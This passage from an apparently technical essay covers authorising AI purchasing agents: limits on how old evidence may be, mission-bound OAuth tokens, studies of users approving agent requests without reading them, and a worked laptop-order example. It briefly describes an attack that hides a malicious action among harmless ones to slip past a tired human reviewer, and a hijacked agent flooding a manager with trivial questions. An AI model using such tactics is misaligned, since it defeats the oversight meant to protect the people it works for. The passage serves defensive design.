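| $10 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| $100 | 9 minutes 42 seconds |
| $1,000 | 58 seconds |
| $5,000 | 12 seconds |

A fixed limit of five minutes would make the agent spend $2 on a question to avoid an expected loss of 10 cents on the $10 order. It would also let the agent place the $5,000 order without asking, at an expected loss of up to $52. The exact figures depend on a guess about λ, but the large difference between small and large purchases does not.

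*Provable Authority* sets its limits by risk, each time someone relies on the evidence. A stored record that nobody has revoked an authorisation is acceptable only if

age of the record ≤ min(limit for the risk level, limit in the organisation's policy)

Every other fact, such as the result of a sanctions check, has its own maximum age. There are three risk levels:

- **Low:** a small, reversible payment to a known recipient. A stored record is enough, up to the longest permitted age.
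- **Standard:** an ordinary payment within established limits. The maximum age is shorter, and the system makes a live check if the evidence has changed or the record is close to its limit.
- **High:** for example, a large or irreversible payment, or one to a new recipient. The system must make a live check and require stronger authentication, further approval or both.

If the evidence is too old, the outcome is "Stale/Unknown", and the organisation's rules decide whether to hold, review or deny the payment.

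In the paper's example, a finance director lets an agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs approval from the director and a second person. The monthly cap keeps an agent from avoiding the stricter checks by splitting a large payment into small ones.

Risk-based limits require more judgement than a fixed limit because someone has to define the risk levels and choose a maximum age for each. The paper comes from ChainIT, which sells the platform, and describes a design rather than a trial. Its approach still suits purchasing better than a single limit, though a single limit remains useful as an upper bound.

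### Authority for a mission instead of a request

All these limits apply to individual requests, which some designers think is the wrong unit. An agent may make hundreds of requests for one task, each with a valid token, after the reason for the task has gone. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, argues that OAuth has no object that represents the approved task, and proposes one called a mission.

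A person approves the mission's goal and the authority it needs. The authorisation server keeps a record of the mission, and issues and renews its tokens only until the mission expires or the person revokes it. The person can therefore end the whole task by revoking the mission, without having to find every token. McGuinness recommends a separate mission for each task, because a broad, permanent one would accumulate unrelated authority.

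This would help with the automatic renewals described earlier if someone notices that the mission should end, but it does not replace the check at the commit. Tokens already issued by the server can keep working until they expire, unless the service checks their status. McGuinness leaves evaluating each action to a separate layer and recommends that layer for agents whose actions have serious consequences.

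In Hardt's draft, a mission is either active or terminated, and a terminated mission can never become active again. A mission may be terminated because, for example, it was completed, revoked, expired or superseded by another mission. An agent that believes it has finished can only propose completion, and the mission counts as completed only if the person accepts.

If the work changes but the mission continues, the agent records an update. The original description stays the same, and Hardt specifies that every token issued for the mission remains valid. This is convenient when a hotel is full and the agent books a similar one nearby. It would be dangerous for the laptop order, because a token for 40 laptops would still work after an update reduced the number to 25. The manager's change should therefore end the old mission as superseded and start a new one. The supplier agent would also need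 a way to look up the mission's status, which Hardt leaves to a later specification.

### People who approve without reading

The confirmation model depends on the manager reading the question, and there is good evidence that people often do not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

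Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But the pattern is similar in ordinary use, where users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

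Some people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and less reliable after that. When the system referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence that they do, but it shows that asking more questions can make a system less safe.

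Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that referred most of them to the reviewer. It never succeeded against a system that referred about a quarter. A hijacked purchasing agent could likewise send the manager many trivial questions before the important one.

Asking less often may not be enough. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action saw 18 requests and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. People who had set their own rules saw about 11 requests but approved 67% of such actions when asked. The groups are not fully comparable, because people with rules were asked only about the kinds of action they had marked "ask", but the number of requests alone does not easily explain the result.

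To account for inattention, the benefit of a question can be multiplied by q, the chance that the answer reveals a change. The agent should then ask when P × loss × q > cost of asking. If q were 13.6%, the break-even loss for the 30-minute-old order would rise from $33 to $243. The manager would probably notice an error in her own order more often than a tester notices a dangerous command, but the agent should still ask fewer questions about small purchases than it would without the adjustment.

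The content of the question also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action a person is asked to approve may not include the information they need. For example, "Buy 40 laptops?" does not mention that the price has risen. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans an agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more mistakes, but people do seem to engage with them more. The agent could therefore show the manager the old price, the new price and the time of her order, and ask her to enter the number of laptops she wants. She would have to do more than click "allow", but this idea needs testing.

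People also correct agents without being asked. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users let agents do more without approval but also interrupt them more often. Giving the manager a reliable way to send corrections may therefore prevent more mistakes than having the agent ask another question.

### The laptop order at 09:30

Suppose the manager's order is L-17, version 1, for 40 laptops at $900 each, and the supplier agent follows the procedure.

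| Check | What the agent finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | All three signatures are valid, and both handovers cover 40 laptops | Pass |
| Use | The approval allows one purchase, which nobody has made | Pass |
| Expiry | The token lasts until 09:35 | Pass |
| Revocation | Nobody has revoked a delegation | Pass |
| Version | At 09:20 the manager replaced version 1 with version 2, for 25 laptops | Refuse the order for 40 |

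The agent tells the purchasing agent why it refused, gets a handover for version 2, and starts again at 09:33. Version 2 passes the first five checks, but the supplier raised the price to $1,100 at 09:25, so 25 laptops would cost $5,000 more than the manager agreed to. Because the agent knows that a premise has changed, it asks the manager how many she wants at the new price, without needing to estimate a probability. She signs version 3, for 20 laptops at $1,100, and the agent checks that version from the beginning before it buys.

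The procedure can also meet less convenient circumstances:

- **The assistant has not recorded the change, and the price is still $900.** Version 1 passes every check. The 15 extra laptops would cost $13,500, so even a probability of 0.6% gives an expected loss of $84. The agent asks the manager, who signs the order for 25. If the order had been for a few cheap cables, the agent would have bought them without asking and would sometimes have been wrong.
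- **The purchasing agent reports at 09:25 that the order is "cancelled", without the manager's signature.** The supplier agent pauses and checks with the order service. It finds version 2, so it requests a handover for 25 laptops and does not drop the purchase.
- **The order service is unreachable.** The agent holds the order and keeps trying. It refuses the order when the token expires at 09:35.
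- **The manager boarded a plane at 09:25 and cannot answer the question about the price.** The agent waits until the token expires and then refuses, unless she has named someone who can decide for her.
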